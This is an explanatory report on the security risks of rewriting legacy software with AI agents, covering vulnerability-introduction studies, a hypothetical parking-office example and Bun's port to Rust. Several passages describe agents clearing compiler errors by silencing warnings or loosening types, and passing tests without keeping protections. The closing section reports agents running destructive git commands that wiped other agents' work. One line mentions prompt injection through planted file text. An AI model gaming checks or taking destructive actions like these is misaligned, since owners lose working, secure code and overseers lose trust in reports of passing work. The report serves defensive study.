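# Security risks of rewriting legacy software with AI agents

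## What a migration by AI agents involves and where it can go wrong

Legacy software is software still in use whose language, platform or authors are no longer readily available. It often has few tests and little documentation. Moving it to a new language, framework or platform is called migration, and until recently a large migration took years. Organisations now give much of this work to AI agents, which are language models that work towards a goal by reading files, running commands and changing code over many steps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that in one month of 2026 individual developers at the company migrated ten code packages of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines. Migrating software this quickly raises the questions of whether the new program protects its data and users as well as the old one did, and whether the migration process itself gives an attacker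 a way in.

### Why owners want to leave, and the argument over COBOL

GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, scored 69 old federal systems in *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) and identified the 11 most in need of modernisation. These were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight used outdated languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven ran with known security flaws. The Environmental Protection Agency cannot repair the flaws in its system without modernising it, so keeping an old system also carries security risks. But modernisation is difficult. The Department of Veterans Affairs has abandoned three attempts since 2001 to modernise its health-record system, and by February 2025 agencies had finished modernising three of the ten critical systems that GAO identified in 2019.

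COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960, is the standard example. Anthropic's *COBOL modernization with AI* (2026) gives an estimate that it handles 95% of cash-machine transactions in the United States, and OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* says it underlies more than 40% of online banking systems. Both companies sell tools for converting COBOL, so these figures are best treated as rough. The people who wrote these systems have largely retired, and few universities teach the language. Vendors have lately added another reason to migrate. An Amazon manager told Whiting (2026), in *Pegasystems-AWS Alliance Targets Legacy Code Conversion, Business Transformation*, that customers want to use AI on their business processes but their old systems prevent it.

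In its post of 23 February 2026, Anthropic argued that COBOL projects had stalled because understanding the old code cost more than rewriting it. It said agents could now do most of the reading by tracing how a program runs, mapping which modules share files, and writing down workflows nobody remembers. Projects that would have taken years would then take quarters. IBM, whose mainframes run much of the world's COBOL, answered the same day. *Lost in Translation* (Thomas, 2026) argued that translating code and modernising a platform are different jobs. Translating mainframe COBOL does not move the operating system, transaction manager, database, encryption, recovery systems or RACF (IBM's access-control software) that the code depends on.

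IBM has an interest in keeping customers on its mainframes, and its own record is mixed. In 2023 its chief research scientist showed Fortune (2023) how IBM's AI would turn COBOL into Java, and in November 2026, in an interview that IBM sponsored, RedMonk's *Bob for IBM Z* (2026) presented IBM's own agent for mainframe code. Thomas also concedes that roughly 40% of COBOL runs on Windows, Linux and other ordinary platforms, where the mainframe argument does not apply. But the argument is sound for security. If RACF controls which clerks may open which records, the COBOL program needs no permission check of its own, and a perfectly faithful Java copy on another platform will have none either.

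Thoughtworks, a consultancy that does this kind of work, takes a position between the two in *Claude Code and COBOL modernization*. It considers COBOL quite readable and says the difficulty is the volume of code. Agents cannot reliably take in tens of millions of lines at once, so they work from summaries of pieces, and engineers still need conventional analysis tools alongside them. Thoughtworks rated Claude Code as exceptional on time and cost, but less highly on drift, the variation between runs of the same request, and on correctness, which includes whether the tool has missed anything. An omission matters a good deal if the missing code is a permission check.

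### Four things people call "replacing legacy code"

Anthropic sorts the migration options into rehosting, refactoring, rewriting and replacing, and IBM adds encapsulation, which wraps COBOL functions as services that newer programs can call. For discussing security, a more useful distinction is how much of the old program survives, and by that measure "migration" covers four different activities.

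Line-by-line translation changes a program's language but keeps its old structure. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* (2026) describes how the French AI company was moving 40,000 lines of an energy operator's reservoir simulator from Fortran 77 to C++. At first, it gave each subroutine to its own agent for a week. The resulting code worked, but memory blocks shared across the Fortran program had become global structures in C++, and the old jumps from line to line remained. A reviewer can compare such a translation with the original side by side, but Thoughtworks points out that direct translation carries old faults into the new language.

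A redesign keeps the task and changes the structure. In Mistral's final version, a routine that had read and written shared memory took explicit inputs and returned a value, while the loop around it moved elsewhere. The new code is better, but it can no longer be compared with the old code line by line. If one of the removed lines was a safety check, someone has to notice that the check belongs somewhere else in the new program.

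An upgrade in place changes the language version or framework a program runs on but hardly changes the owner's own logic. The security of the result depends heavily on the new libraries and their settings. Researchers also test agents on this kind of migration. Amazon Science's *Leaderboard* tracks how well agents move projects from Java 8 to Java 17, and DAPLab's *ScarfBench* tests them on moving business applications from one Java framework to another.

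In the last activity, an AI agent replaces the old program instead of converting it. For example, an owner might switch off the program that processed benefit claims and have an agent read and act on each claim. The agent is then part of the running system, with access to live records, and there may be no fixed code to review or test line by line. Most of what follows concerns the other three activities, which produce an ordinary program.

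### A small program and its parts

In a hypothetical example, a town's parking office runs a COBOL program called FINES. A clerk types an eight-digit notice number at a terminal that accepts only digits, and the program looks up the notice and prints the amount owed. An AI agent rewrites FINES in JavaScript as a web page so that residents can look up their own fines.

The new program has to produce receipts as PDF files. The agent uses a third-party package for this, which we can call receipt-maker. Receipt-maker is now a dependency of FINES, and it relies on another package, font-reader, which is therefore a transitive dependency. Nobody at the town chose font-reader, and probably nobody there knows its name. Both packages come from a package registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A one-line command installs a package from the registry by name. The project's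 manifest lists the packages that FINES uses directly, often with a range of acceptable versions. Its lockfile records the exact versions installed, including font-reader's, so that the next build can use the same ones.

Whenever someone changes the code, a build machine fetches the packages, assembles the program and runs the tests. Programmers call this continuous integration, or CI. The machine often holds passwords and keys because it also publishes the finished program.

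A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something the owner did not mean to allow. Suppose a researcher finds that an attacker can use a specially made font file to take over any program that uses font-reader. Once the flaw is public, it gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which catalogues specific flaws in specific products. A scanner can then check the town's lockfile against the list and flag font-reader.

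FINES has a second flaw, which the agent introduced. The new code inserts whatever the visitor types directly into a database query. The old terminal accepted only digits, but the web page accepts any text, so a visitor can enter a fragment of SQL and retrieve everyone's fines. This type of flaw is called SQL injection and is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which lists types of weakness rather than individual cases. The flaw in FINES will probably never have a CVE number because the program belongs to one town. A scanner that reads only the lockfile will miss it, and so will every test that uses an eight-digit number.

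### The stages of a migration

Teams differ in their methods, but the accounts from Anthropic and Mistral share the same broad steps: inventory, rules, translation, compilation, testing and release. Security can weaken at each step.

The inventory lists the parts of the old program and how they depend on each other. Mistral drew a tree of every routine and the routines it calls, then had more than a hundred agents document it, starting with the routines that call no others and using old PDFs and comments in the code. Some protections, like the terminal in the parking office, are not in anything the agents read. *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) describes old systems whose repositories no longer fully show how they behave. It advises that a person, never the agent, should mark the sensitive areas, such as authentication, billing and permissions, and that no agent should rewrite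 them unsupervised. Reading the files is also a risk, because an attacker can plant text in one that the agent then treats as an instruction (prompt injection).

Next the team sets rules for how each feature of the old language should appear in the new one. In Anthropic's process all the agents follow these rules, so the rule for database queries could either put the parking-office flaw into every file that queries the database or keep it out of all of them. Anthropic recommends translating a few files as a trial and then discarding the translations. In one port, such a trial exposed two critical problems before they could spread across 1,448 files.

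Agents translate the code in parallel, with some writing and others reviewing. In Anthropic's version, two reviewers check each piece separately, a third agent settles disagreements, and the translating agent flags whatever it cannot convert with confidence. Mistakes it makes with confidence go unflagged. For example, it may drop a check that seems to serve no purpose, or fill a gap with a package nobody has examined. Engineers may miss these mistakes too, since Anthropic advises them to "review loop results, not code" at this scale.

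A compiler translates the new code into a form a machine can run and lists any errors, which further agents work through. An agent can repair the cause of an error, or it can remove the error less safely by loosening a type, silencing a warning or adding another package. The compiler accepts any of these changes if the code follows the language's rules, but those rules don't cover access permissions, such as who may see whose parking fines.

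Testing compares the new program with the old. Before any translation begins, Anthropic has teams build tests that can run against both programs and check that they fail on deliberately broken code. For one port from Python to TypeScript, which produced 165,000 lines over a weekend, the developer started with seven real-world scenarios and later had Claude write and run a broader suite over four nights. Old business systems often lack the data for such tests. In *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, Lingamneni (2026) had agents search for inputs that would reach the unexplored parts of COBOL programs, and covered 91.9% of the branches in one production-like program. The Java version matched the original in every accepted test.

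Measured success depends heavily on the tests. OpenAI's models had to move COBOL applications to other languages, and a migration counted only if its output was byte-for-byte identical on every hidden test. *ChatGPT ya programa en COBOL* (Miranda, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 97.9% of the time when allowed to reason at length. The same model passed only 65% of the hidden tests in the first version of Vals AI's *Code Migration*, which covers 30 programs in modern languages and ten in COBOL. The top model on that benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached about 70% in October 2026. In 120 migrations between modern languages, only one model passed every test for a program, and it did so six times. The two results do not conflict, because the programs differ and the effort settings may too. But an owner who hears that a migration "passed all tests" learns little without knowing which tests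 were used. Both benchmarks score whether the new program's behaviour matches the old one's, so a program can pass every test and still accept an untested input that it should refuse.

Release is the stage at which the new program takes over real work. Anthropic recommends moving one component at a time, with old and new code running side by side, and Thoughtworks describes copying and synchronising data between them. This makes mistakes easier to reverse, but it temporarily leaves two systems to defend, plus connections between them that may have wide access to both. The period may be long because, according to Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects*, agents can finish in months but the overall pace depends on change management. Somebody also has to switch off the old system. GAO says any modernisation plan must contain three things, including a decision about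 what to do with the old system, and only three of the 11 critical systems it examined had plans with all three.

### Three places where risk enters

These weaknesses enter a migration through the translated code, the packages it uses, or the transformation pipeline, which consists of the agents, prompts, tools, credentials, tests and build machines that turn the old program into the new one. A check on one can completely miss problems in the others. In the parking office, a careful reader of the new code could find the pasted database query, and a scan of the lockfile could find the faulty version of font-reader. Even if the town fixed both, an attacker who had stolen a key from the build machine could replace the finished program just before release. Residents would then be using the attacker's program, although the town's source code and packages were sound.

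## Code that works the same can still be less secure

When the old and new programs give the same results in a migration's tests, they are functionally equivalent on the inputs tested. Security preservation, by contrast, means that the new program keeps the old one's protections, including against inputs that no test covers.

### One changed line

Suppose the parking office also has a Java program that looks up a resident's permit by surname. It gives the database a query with a gap in it and supplies the surname separately:

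```java
q = db.prepareStatement("SELECT plate FROM permits WHERE surname = ?");
q.setString(1, surname);
```

Programmers call this a parameterised query. The database knows the structure of the query before the surname arrives, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as a name and nothing more. An agent translates the program into Python and writes:

```python
db.execute("SELECT plate FROM permits WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'")
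```

This version pastes the surname into the text of the query, as the FINES web page did with notice numbers. The office has tests for forty surnames, including a blank one and a few that aren't in the table, and both programs give the same answers. Then a visitor types `' OR '1'='1`. The Java program looks for a resident with that surname and finds nobody. In the Python program, the first apostrophe ends the surname early and the rest becomes part of the query. Since '1' equals '1' in every row, the page lists every permit in town. A test for the surname O'Brien would have exposed the flaw by accident, because its apostrophe also breaks the Python query, but nobody had written one.

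If the two programs agreed on every possible input, this flaw could not exist, because the attack is itself an input. Tests cover only some inputs. Differential fuzzing can cover more by running both programs on large numbers of generated inputs. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a single mismatch disproves equivalence, but a finite run without one shows much less. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026), which presents a method for checking a translation while the model is still writing it, gives the same warning about its own results.

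A rewritten program could match the original on every input and still be less secure. This can happen when a COBOL program relies on RACF, the mainframe's access-control software, for its permission checks. Sometimes the new program should also behave differently from the old one. If an overlong input lets an attacker take over an old C program, the translation should not reproduce that flaw.

*CRUSTPairs* (2026) reports that developers of C-to-Rust translation tools judge them almost entirely on whether the output compiles and passes the original tests. The paper treats this as the right main criterion, but notes that old C code is the most likely to have no tests.

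*When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model Kimi-2.6 wrote three new programs that reassemble network messages from fragments. All three passed every public test, yet 8 of 9, 8 of 9 and 6 of 7 conclusive attacks on them succeeded. The programs sorted and joined the fragments without checking for overlaps, although the model's instructions included the overlap rule. Under a different setup, the same model wrote an explicit check, and only 2 of 27 attacks succeeded. The tests checked that the programs reassembled messages correctly, but never required them to reject input. A migration's tests have the same gap if engineers build them from records of normal use.

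Feedback from such tests can even make code less secure. Attacks on web programs written by another model, MiniMax-2.5, succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests to work with and 42% when it could repair its code until the tests passed. The rate was again 25% in a third setup, so this result from one model doesn't establish a general rule. But the mechanism is plausible, because an agent can rewrite code to pass a test without protecting anything the test doesn't check.

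### Counting the protections that disappear

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Code Crosses Borders*, measured how often translation does this. They assembled 720 files in Java, PHP, C and C++, of which 480 had a vulnerability that was already patched and 240 were still vulnerable. About 85% came from real projects, and the researchers wrote the rest as simplified versions of real cases. The flaws belong to nine CWE categories. Most files are 500 to 1,600 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), or very roughly 50 to 150 lines.

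Five models translated the files: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen2.5-Coder, all released between May 2024 and March 2025. They translated the Java and PHP files into both Python and Go, and the C and C++ files into Rust, producing 6,000 translations. Every model received the same prompt, which asked for code that worked like the original, had no syntax errors and used no unnecessary outside packages. The prompt did not mention security. The models had one attempt at each file and could not compile or run anything.

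Two security researchers then judged each translation separately, knowing the type of flaw and where the patch was in the original. A third settled disagreements, using a language model's output as an aid, and the team rechecked a tenth of the cases. The reviewers read the code but did not run it, so "functionally correct" here is a reviewer's judgement, not a test result.

From these judgements they calculated the functional correctness rate (FCR), the vulnerability introduction rate (VIR) and the vulnerability preservation rate (VPR):

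- FCR = (1/N) Σ f(sᵢ, tᵢ)
- VIR = (1/Nₚ) Σ [sec(sᵢ) ≠ sec(tᵢ)], over patched files
- VPR = (1/Nᵥ) Σ [sec(sᵢ) = sec(tᵢ)], over vulnerable files

Here sᵢ is an original file and tᵢ is its translation. The function f is 1 if the translation works like the original and 0 if it doesn't, and sec indicates whether code is vulnerable. Square brackets equal 1 when the statement inside them is true. N, Nₚ and Nᵥ are the numbers of translations in each group. VIR is the share of translations of secure code that are vulnerable, and VPR is the share of translations of vulnerable code that stay vulnerable.

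On average the FCR was 63.3%, the VIR 36.9% and the VPR 65.4%. For the VIR, each model translated the 360 patched Java and PHP files into two languages each and the 120 patched C and C++ files into one. That makes 840 translations per model and 4,200 in all, of which 1,549 were vulnerable. The same calculation gives 1,800 translations of vulnerable files, and the old flaw was gone in about 620 of them. Translation therefore removes some flaws and introduces others, and its net effect on a whole system depends on how much of the old code was vulnerable.

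These averages don't show how many of the vulnerable translations also worked properly. An owner would most want to know this, because those translations get through testing. Among translations from Java to Python, 63.1% worked and 42.6% were vulnerable. The published percentages match whole numbers of files only if both rates refer to the patched files, so the two can be added. They total 105.7%, which means at least 5.7% of those translations both worked and were vulnerable. The true share is higher unless every broken translation was also vulnerable, which seems unlikely.

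### Which languages and which flaws

| Translation | FCR | VIR | VPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to Python | 63.1% | 42.6% | 69.3% |
| Java to Go | 60.1% | 38.5% | 65.7% |
| PHP to Python | 62.9% | 41.5% | 75.7% |
| PHP to Go | 62.0% | 37.6% | 72.7% |
| C/C++ to Rust | 70.5% | 18.2% | 54.5% |

Rust has by far the best results, but its compiler protects only code that stays within its safety rules. The comparison also favors Rust because all the C and C++ files concerned memory errors, which Rust was designed to prevent. None concerned SQL injection or the other web flaws that made up the Java and PHP sets, so the table can't show how a web application would fare in Rust.

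The differences between models were nearly as large. GPT-4o mini had a VIR of 45.0%, compared with 28.6% for Qwen2.5-Max. Translations by Qwen2.5-Coder, which specialises in programming, worked correctly more often than GPT-4o mini's and introduced fewer flaws, but they preserved more of the old ones (71.9% against 68.6%), possibly because they were more faithful to the original code. All the models made more security errors in longer and more complex files, which is discouraging for legacy systems, where a single file can run to thousands of lines.

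The type of flaw mattered a great deal:

| Flaw | VIR | VPR | Most common kind of error, as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 48.7% | 61.0% | Output encoding, 46.8% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 43.0% | 70.0% | Security functions, 58.2% |
| Access to files outside a permitted folder (CWE-22) | 39.7% | 73.0% | Input checks, 62.1% |
| Exposure of sensitive data (CWE-200) | 39.3% | 78.0% | Data protection, 40.3% |
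| Code injection (CWE-94) | 37.7% | 62.0% | Security functions, 41.0% |
| Poor input validation (CWE-20) | 31.7% | 81.0% | Input checks, 51.8% |
| Use of memory after its release (CWE-416) | 21.0% | 54.3% | Memory handling, 77.4% |
| Writing or reading outside a buffer (CWE-787 and CWE-125) | 15.3% | 54.7% | Memory handling, 48.2% |

Cross-site scripting, the worst case, lets an attacker put a script into a web page so that other visitors' browsers run it. The usual protection is to encode text before adding it to the page, so that the browser displays the script instead of running it. The right encoding depends on where in the page the text will appear, and a translator can easily lose track of that.

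Poor input validation had the lowest VIR outside the memory errors but the highest VPR of any category. Chang and colleagues conclude that models copy the visible structure of a check without understanding whether the check is adequate. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it, because the experiment measured only outcomes. The VPR differences are also rough, because each of the six web-related categories had only 20 vulnerable files.

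### Where the protections went

The researchers spent 500 person-hours sorting the 1,549 failures by cause. Problems with input validation and filtering accounted for 34.9%. Usually a check or filtering function was missing, but in 6.9% of all failures the check was still there with different limits. Errors with security functions and libraries made up 32.7%, problems with output encoding and data protection 17.8%, memory and resource handling 10.9%, and lost framework protections 3.7%.

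The errors with security functions deserve the most attention from anyone planning a migration, because they arise from differences between the two languages. A programmer who knows only the new language might see nothing odd in the result. In the simplest case, the translated code contains no equivalent of the secure function. This happened in 43.7% of the SQL injection failures. Chang and colleagues saw models replace Java's `PreparedStatement` with concatenated strings in Python, as in the permit example. In other cases, the model chose an unsafe function, or one that looked like the right counterpart but behaved differently.

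Two standard functions, which are not taken from Chang's data, look equivalent but handle a leading slash differently. In Java, `new File("/reports", name)` treats the name as lying inside the reports folder even if it begins with a slash, so a request for `/etc/passwd` becomes `/reports/etc/passwd`, which presumably does not exist. The obvious Python translation, `os.path.join("/reports", name)`, discards the folder when the name begins with a slash and returns `/etc/passwd`, a real system file. Tests that use only ordinary file names will not detect the difference, because both versions handle those names the same way.

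Go has two standard packages for filling in templates, and programs use them in almost the same way. `html/template` encodes inserted text for safe use in web pages, while `text/template` inserts it unchanged. If a translator imports `text/template` by mistake, only one line differs and the pages look right with ordinary input, but a script entered as a user's name can run in the browser of anyone who views the page.

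Lost framework protections may be more common in real migrations than the 3.7% reported in Chang's study. Some web frameworks automatically encode output or reject forged requests, and the settings for this are often in a different file from the code they protect. The models in that study translated one file at a time, so neither they nor the reviewers could see protections set in other files.

### Reviewers, scanners and warnings in the prompt

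Human reviewers did not catch these flaws reliably. Chang and colleagues showed eight translations to 30 developers of varying experience, who identified the vulnerabilities with an average accuracy of 49.6%. If they only had to choose between safe and vulnerable, guessing would have been about as accurate. The senior developers reached 67.2% but took 639 seconds on average, compared with 245 for the juniors. Mismatched security functions were the hardest flaws to find according to 43.3% of the developers. The study was small, and a team working on its own system would know things these developers didn't. Still, a plan that relies on one engineer reading the new code at the end looks weak.

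Conventional scanners also performed poorly on 60 Python translations. CodeQL, which is widely used, found only 29.2% of the vulnerable translations, though most of its alarms were correct. Bandit found 66.7%, but half its alarms were false. The researchers' own system, in which several language models examine the code and another settles disagreements, found 76.0%, and 82.6% of its alarms were correct. It had an advantage because its prompt included the original code, the type of flaw and the location of the patch.

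Chang and colleagues also tried to prevent the flaws. They took 67 files whose translations had been vulnerable under the original prompt and had GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 translate them again with general instructions to write secure code. This left 74.6% of GPT-4o mini's translations and 88.8% of DeepSeek-V3's vulnerable. Their second method was to search a collection of 128 written analyses of earlier failures and add up to three about similar code to the prompt. This left 67.2% of GPT-4o mini's translations and 66.7% of DeepSeek-V3's vulnerable.

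The paper correctly presents this as a reduction of about a third, but the starting failure rate was 100% because the researchers had chosen only failures. About two thirds of them remained even with the better remedy. Any change in the prompt's wording might have produced some of the improvement, and the researchers did not test whether the longer prompts made previously secure translations insecure. DeepSeek-V3's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of 67, so that model's sample was probably a different size.

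### A survey in which translation helped

*SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a December 2025 survey of security in AI programming tools, reported a more encouraging result. It used 199 short programs from an earlier study, written by human developers and AI assistants. The programs encrypted text, signed messages, restricted access to a folder, inserted records into a database or formatted whole numbers. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, translated them into Python, Java, C, Rust and Go. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each program was vulnerable, and found flaws in 80.3% of the originals and 65.0% of the translations. The share of flawed translations ranged from 58.6% for Gemini to 70.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3.

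Most of the gain came from two tasks. In the signing programs, the models consistently replaced Python's insecure random-number generators with secure ones, and in the number-formatting programs, moving away from C removed memory and arithmetic errors. Encryption and folder access hardly improved. SQL injection persisted in every target language, and translating into C introduced new pointer errors. A model may well have learned the standard fix for a weak random-number generator and apply it without being asked.

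The paper gives two conflicting figures for the share of the 199 original programs that its labels mark as vulnerable. It counts 143 as secure and 56 as insecure, which makes 28% vulnerable, but elsewhere it gives the share as 76.2%. If 28% were right, translation would have made the code much worse. The higher figure is more plausible because Claude flagged 80.3% of the originals and its F1 score against the labels, a measure that combines missed flaws and false alarms, was 0.875. With only 28% of the programs vulnerable, flagging that many could not have produced a score above about 0.52. The secure and insecure counts were probably swapped. Claude also graded its own translations along with those of the other models, which might have biased the results in its favour.

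The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. If 76.2% of a set of programs are vulnerable and Chang's average rates apply, about 59% will be vulnerable after translation, which is also an improvement. Wu and colleagues started with mostly vulnerable code, so translation had many more chances to remove vulnerabilities than to introduce them. Chang's VIR measures how many secure programs became vulnerable, which Wu's overall before-and-after rate cannot show. The VIR is therefore more relevant to an owner whose old system has had twenty years of security patches.

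### What may have changed with newer models and agents

The models Chang tested are old by the standards of late 2026, and their average FCR was only 63.3%, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol's migrations almost always matched the original in OpenAI's COBOL test. Chang's models with higher FCRs mostly had lower VIRs too, so a current model would probably introduce fewer flaws. How many fewer is unknown, because no one appears to have repeated the VIR measurement on 2026 models or agents.

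The single prompt is another limitation. It didn't mention security, and it told the models to avoid unnecessary packages, which may have discouraged them from importing a secure library. An agent in a real migration can also compile the code, run tests and hand its work to a reviewing agent. These steps should remove many functional errors, but they will improve security only if the tests include attacks or the reviewer looks for missing protections.

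The choice of files probably raises the VIR as well, because every file in the set either had a serious flaw or had once had one. Such files are a sensible test of whether models preserve protections, but many files in a business system contain no such protections. The 36.9% figure is therefore better evidence about the few files that handle passwords, permissions, queries and uploads, and is not a reasonable estimate for all the files in a migration.

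The closest test of a newer agent comes from Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026). In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, they used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to translate six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. They put 20 historical vulnerabilities back into one of these, a JavaScript interpreter called mujs, and tried the original attacks on the translation. Fourteen vulnerabilities were gone, four no longer corrupted memory but could still make the program fail in some other way, and two remained. The VPR is 10% if only the last two are counted and 30% if the four partly fixed ones are included, compared with 54.5% for Chang's C and C++ files.

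This is encouraging, but it is only one program, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have seen the published repairs in training. They also didn't measure how many new vulnerabilities the translation introduced. All six translated programs passed every test the agents had been given, but only 62% to 92% of a separate set that the agents never saw. Some of those failures could be due to lost protections.

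Researchers already have methods for testing whether new code both works and is secure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) gives six agents, among them Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, 450 programming tasks and reports how often the same attempt passes both a functional and a security test suite. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) uses security tests that run each program on an attack and count a flaw only if the program misbehaves. It calls code that passes the functional tests "functionally plausible", a term migration teams could also use. Running both kinds of test on translated programs would show what share of them work but are vulnerable, which Chang's averages leave out.

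When a migration also redesigns the program, the agent may work from a description of the old system and never see a particular check. Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Driven Development Benchmark*, asked an agent running GPT-5.3-Codex to build a tennis court booking system from a written specification. Such a document may say that users can change and cancel bookings without saying that they can't cancel somebody else's. With no explicit security requirements, the system typically failed 50 of 221 hidden tests. Adding a general industry security standard reduced this to 42, and adding rules written for this application reduced it to 36. The tests covered ordinary functions as well as security, and the agent was not translating old code. But the improvement from application-specific rules suggests that a team should write down who may do what in the old system before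 an agent redesigns it.

Where protections exist in the code, software can help keep track of them. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) describes a system for repeated AI edits that first marks functions whose names suggest validation, sanitising or authentication. Because names are unreliable, it also traces the code from sensitive operations, such as database queries, back towards the user's input to find the checks in between. An agent must submit a request before moving a marked check, and another agent verifies that the new version covers everything the old one did. For the most critical checks, the system requires evidence of equivalence or an additional security review. The system would probably have caught a deleted permission check in the parking office's Java program, but it would have found nothing to mark in FINES, whose only protection was the terminal.

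## Moving to a memory-safe language

Translations from C and C++ into Rust introduced flaws less than half as often as the other translations that Chang and colleagues tested. Rust's compiler rules out many memory errors, which let an attacker read or change parts of a program's memory that should be inaccessible. Preventing these errors may be an owner's whole reason for migrating an old C program. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, has an unusually well-documented migration to Rust. In May 2026 its creator used AI agents to move more than half a million lines of code into Rust in 11 days.

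### Three memory errors and how Rust prevents them

A program requests a block of memory to store data and releases, or frees, the block when it has finished with it. In C and in Zig, the newer language that Bun's developers had used, the programmer decides when to free each block. Suppose a parking program in C frees a resident's record when a clerk closes the notice, but the printing routine still holds the record's address. If the program has reused that block for the next resident, the receipt shows the wrong person's details. This error is called a use-after-free. It is more dangerous if an attacker can choose what goes into the reused block, because the block may have held the address of the code to run next, and the attacker can put a different address there.

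A double-free happens when two parts of a program free the same block of memory. The program may then give that block to two parts of the program at once, and each overwrites the other's data. Out-of-bounds access means reading or writing past the end of a block. A read can reveal a password stored next to the block, and a write can change whatever is there.

Rust's compiler prevents use-after-free and double-free by checking ownership rules before the program runs. Every value has one owner, usually a variable, and Rust frees the value once, when the owner goes out of use. Passing a value to a function can transfer ownership, and the old name then stops working:

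```rust
let record = load_record(notice);
archive(record);          // archive now owns the record and will free it
print_receipt(&record);   // the compiler rejects this line
```

A function that only reads a value can borrow it through a reference, and the compiler rejects any reference that might outlive the value. The compiler also allows either several references that read a value or one that can change it, but never both at once. Without this rule, one part of a program could enlarge a list, possibly moving it in memory, while another part was still reading the old location.

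Rust usually has to check for out-of-bounds access while the program runs, because the length of a list isn't always known when the program is compiled. If a program tries to read the tenth item in a list of nine, Rust is designed to stop it. This stop, called a panic, can take a service offline, but it doesn't expose the neighbouring memory to an attacker.

### What "unsafe" suspends

Some necessary code can't satisfy these rules. A program that calls a C library, for example, depends on behaviour the Rust compiler can't see. For such cases Rust has the keyword `unsafe`, which allows five things that ordinary Rust forbids:

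- following a raw pointer, a bare memory address that the compiler doesn't track
- calling a function marked unsafe, which includes most C functions
- using a global variable that can change
- reading a union, in which several types of data share the same memory
- declaring that a type meets certain requirements the compiler can't check

The compiler still applies the ownership rules to ordinary references inside an unsafe block, but the programmer has to make sure that the five extra operations that the block allows are used safely. A mistake causes undefined behaviour, which means the compiler has relied on a false assumption and the language no longer guarantees what the program will do. The effects can appear in code far from the block.

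Unsafe code can also hide inside a function that looks safe:

```rust
fn item(list: &[u8], i: usize) -> u8 {
    unsafe { *list.as_ptr().add(i) }
}
```

This function skips the bounds check, but the compiler accepts it. Safe code can call it with `i` set to a million, and the program will try to read memory far past the end of the list. Rust programmers call such a function unsound. Its author should either add the check or mark the function `unsafe`, so that callers know they must make sure `i` is within bounds.

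People who call a Rust program safe may therefore mean different things. They may mean that the language is safe, so a program written entirely in safe Rust has none of the memory errors above. This is well founded, apart from occasional bugs in the compiler and the standard library. They may mean that a particular program benefits from this safety, which depends on how much of it is written in safe Rust and whether its unsafe blocks and C libraries are correct. Or they may mean that the program is secure, which is a much larger claim because safe Rust allows vulnerabilities such as SQL injection, just as Python does.

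### Why Bun moved

Bun runs JavaScript programs, installs their packages and runs their tests. It gets more than 22 million downloads a month, and Anthropic's Claude Code runs on it. Bun's creator described its port to Rust in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner did much of the work with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so Sumner has an interest in the result but is quite open about mistakes.

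JavaScript frees memory automatically and Zig does not, and Bun constantly passes values between the two. The last Zig version fixed use-after-free errors in the compression, HTTP/2 and UDP code, an out-of-bounds write, and a double-free in the CSS parser. The team was already running its tests with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. But Zig programmers have to write clean-up code wherever it is needed, and they sometimes forget it or run it twice, whereas Rust runs it automatically.

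In the Zig version of Bun, every call to the bundler, which combines a project's files, leaked about 3 MB of memory. After 2,000 calls, the process used 6,745 MB, compared with 609 MB in the Rust version. An earlier attempt to fix the leak in Zig was never merged because the language's lack of automatic clean-up made the team less confident that the fix was correct.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year for the port, with other work on Bun stopped. The agents cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

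### Eleven days with 64 agents

The old program had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner chose a close translation with the same structure and left the tidying for later. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to write each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers into a guide. Agents then traced every field of every data structure to work out how long its memory had to last, because programmers often have to specify this in Rust but not in Zig. After a trial on three files, the agents started on the rest.

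For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others reviewed it only to find reasons it was wrong, and another applied their corrections. At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once in four copies of the repository and produced about 1,300 lines a minute of code that did not yet run.

The reviewers caught memory errors. In one case, an agent's code passed a pipe (a channel between two programs) to a C library to close. The library closes pipes a little later and then calls a function that frees the pipe's memory. But Rust had already freed that memory automatically when the block of code ended, so the library used freed memory and the function then freed it again. The code compiled because the compiler couldn't detect that the C library would keep the address. Zig frees nothing automatically, so a close translation into Rust can introduce this error even if the original was correct.

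The agents also interfered with each other's work. About two minutes into the full run, one agent ran `git stash`, which sets aside every uncommitted change in the folder, including those of the other agents. Another restored stashed changes, and a third ran a command that discards uncommitted work. Sumner changed the instructions to forbid these commands and divided the work among the four copies.

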